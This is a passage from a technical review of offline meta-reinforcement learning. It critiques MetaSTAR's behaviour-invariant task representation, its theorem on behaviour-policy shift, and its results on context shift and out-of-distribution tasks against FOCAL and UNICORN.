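The world-model loss alone did badly when only the target speed varied, because the encoder did not separate the tasks. Adding it to the contrastive loss clearly helped on the cheetah's and finger's speeds, where the test values lie within the training range. It made little difference in the last three rows, where they lie outside it. The reason may be that prediction gives similar tasks similar vectors, which makes the space between them meaningful, while a contrastive loss pushes all training tasks apart. The world-model loss would then help with tasks that fall between the training tasks, but not necessarily with tasks outside their range.

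The world model also contributes through the latent codes. In the few-shot test on in-distribution cheetah-speed tasks, FOCAL, an earlier method that relies on a contrastive loss, scored 516 with ordinary states and 721 with SPC's latent codes. The full SPC scored 764. Most of the gain in this case therefore came from a better description of the robot's state rather than better inference of the task.

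### MetaSTAR: separating the task from the behaviour policy

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, start from a measure of how much the task vector reveals about the behaviour policy. They split the recorded experience $X$ into states and actions, $X_b$, which depend on the behaviour policy, and rewards and next states, $X_t$, which depend on the task. The information in the task vector then splits in the same way:

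$$I(m; X) = I(m; X_t \mid X_b) + I(m; X_b).$$

The aim is to make the first term on the right large, so that $m$ captures how the task responds to actions, and to keep the second small. In the corridor, the second term causes the robot's error.

Their method, MetaSTAR, works as follows:

1. Encode each state and the previous reward as a random latent vector.
2. Train a transformer to predict the distribution of the next latent vector from the earlier vectors and actions.
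3. Read the task vector $m$ from the transformer's output, and train it with FOCAL's contrastive loss.
4. Start from eight real steps, imagine between one and eight more with the current policy, and train the policy on both real and imagined data.

The last step could make policy shift worse, because the policy might learn to exploit errors in the model. MetaSTAR therefore adds a penalty to the loss of its value estimate $Q$:

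$$\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_{\text{imagined}}[Q(s, m, a)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{dataset}}[Q(s, m, a)]\right).$$

Minimising this term lowers the estimated returns of states and actions that the policy reaches in imagination and raises the estimates for recorded ones. This discourages the policy from relying on outcomes that the data don't support.

### What MetaSTAR's theorems cover

Theorem 3.4 of the paper compares two behaviour policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, on the same task $w$. If the loss for predicting the next latent vector is at most $\varepsilon$, then

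$$\mathrm{TV}\left(p(m \mid w, \pi),\; p(m \mid w, \pi')\right) \le \sqrt{2\varepsilon},$$

where TV is the total variation distance. With a small $\varepsilon$, the task vector would be almost independent of who collected the data. This is a statement about a shift in behaviour policy within one task. It doesn't bound any error on a new task, whether in-distribution or OOD, and it doesn't bound the agent's return.

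The proof also assumes much of what it sets out to show. It requires that a low prediction loss keeps the distribution of $m$ close to a single reference distribution for each task, whichever policy collected the data. Qian and colleagues justify this by assuming a well-specified model and enough training, but they don't derive it. It can fail in the corridor, where an encoder can lower its prediction error on the stored data by using the actions as evidence. In addition, MetaSTAR's world-model losses train the transformer that produces $m$ but don't contain $m$ themselves, so only the contrastive loss applies to it directly.

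Even if the assumption holds, the theorem guarantees little about the trained system. The bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5, because a total variation distance cannot exceed 1. Like Dreamer, MetaSTAR switches off its prediction loss once the loss falls below a threshold, which it sets to 1, so training never pushes $\varepsilon$ below 0.5.

### Stored context against the agent's own

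Qian and colleagues' experiments measure context shift more directly by letting each agent infer held-out, in-distribution tasks either from stored data or from experience it had collected itself. UNICORN, one of the earlier methods, combines a contrastive loss with one-step prediction. The returns are averages over three seeds.

| Problem | MetaSTAR, stored / own | UNICORN, stored / own | FOCAL, stored / own |
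|---|---|---|---|
| Ant's direction | 236 / 230 | 210 / 140 | 194 / 115 |
| Cheetah's speed | −33 / −60 | −32 / −56 | −36 / −57 |
| Cheetah's speed, sparse reward | 296 / 260 | 238 / 212 | 242 / 196 |
| Goal on a half-circle, sparse reward | 42 / 21 | 40 / 6 | 28 / 5 |

On the ant, MetaSTAR lost almost none of its return when it had to collect its own context, while the other two lost a third or more. On the half-circle it lost half, still much less than the others. On the cheetah with ordinary rewards it had no advantage. MetaSTAR reduces context shift in some problems but doesn't remove it. The data probably helped all the methods, because each dataset contains an agent's whole training history, including early exploration that looks much the same in every task.

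In ablations on these in-distribution tasks, removing the world-model loss generally lowered returns, most visibly on the ant and with sparse rewards. Removing the penalty on imagined returns also hurt performance on many problems, though it slightly improved results on a hopper with varying physics.

### MetaSTAR at the edges of its training range

Qian and colleagues held out the edges of each training range for the OOD tests. The scores are from the last episode of online adaptation.

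| Problem | Training range | OOD test range | MetaSTAR, in-distribution | MetaSTAR, OOD | FOCAL, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant's direction | 45° to 315° | Less than 45° either side of 0° | 269 | 59 | 0 |
| Cheetah's speed | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0 to 0.5, 2.5 to 3 | −53 | −107 | −115 |
| Cheetah's speed, sparse reward | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0 to 0.5, 2.5 to 3 | 269 | 142 | 119 |
| Goal on a half-circle, sparse reward | 22.5° to 157.5° | The 22.5° at each end | 36 | 7 | 7 |

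MetaSTAR has a clear lead only on the ant, and even there it lost 78% of its return. The missing directions form a quarter of the circle, so running in the nearest training direction would have kept about 90% of the return. The agent must often have run much further from the target direction than that. Meta-DT lost nothing on a gap of the same size, but the two studies used different datasets and test procedures, so they don't show which method generalises better to unseen directions.

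On the cheetah with ordinary rewards, the penalty at each step is the difference between the actual and target speeds, plus a small amount for effort. The test speeds are on average 0.25 outside the training range. Over 200 steps, an agent that ran at the nearest training speed would lose about 50 more than usual, and MetaSTAR lost 54 more. It may therefore have treated the new speeds much like the nearest training speeds. In the sparse version, any speed within 0.5 of the target earns a reward, so the nearest training speed would have earned one on every test task. MetaSTAR still lost almost half its return, and UNICORN's return of 135 was close to MetaSTAR's.

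On the half-circle, the agent gets a reward only within 0.2 of the goal. An agent that stopped at the correct end of the training arc would still get rewards for about half the test goals. MetaSTAR's return of 7 was no better than the earlier methods' returns of 6 to 10. None of the ablations covers these OOD tests, so they don't show how much the world model contributed to MetaSTAR's lead on the ant.
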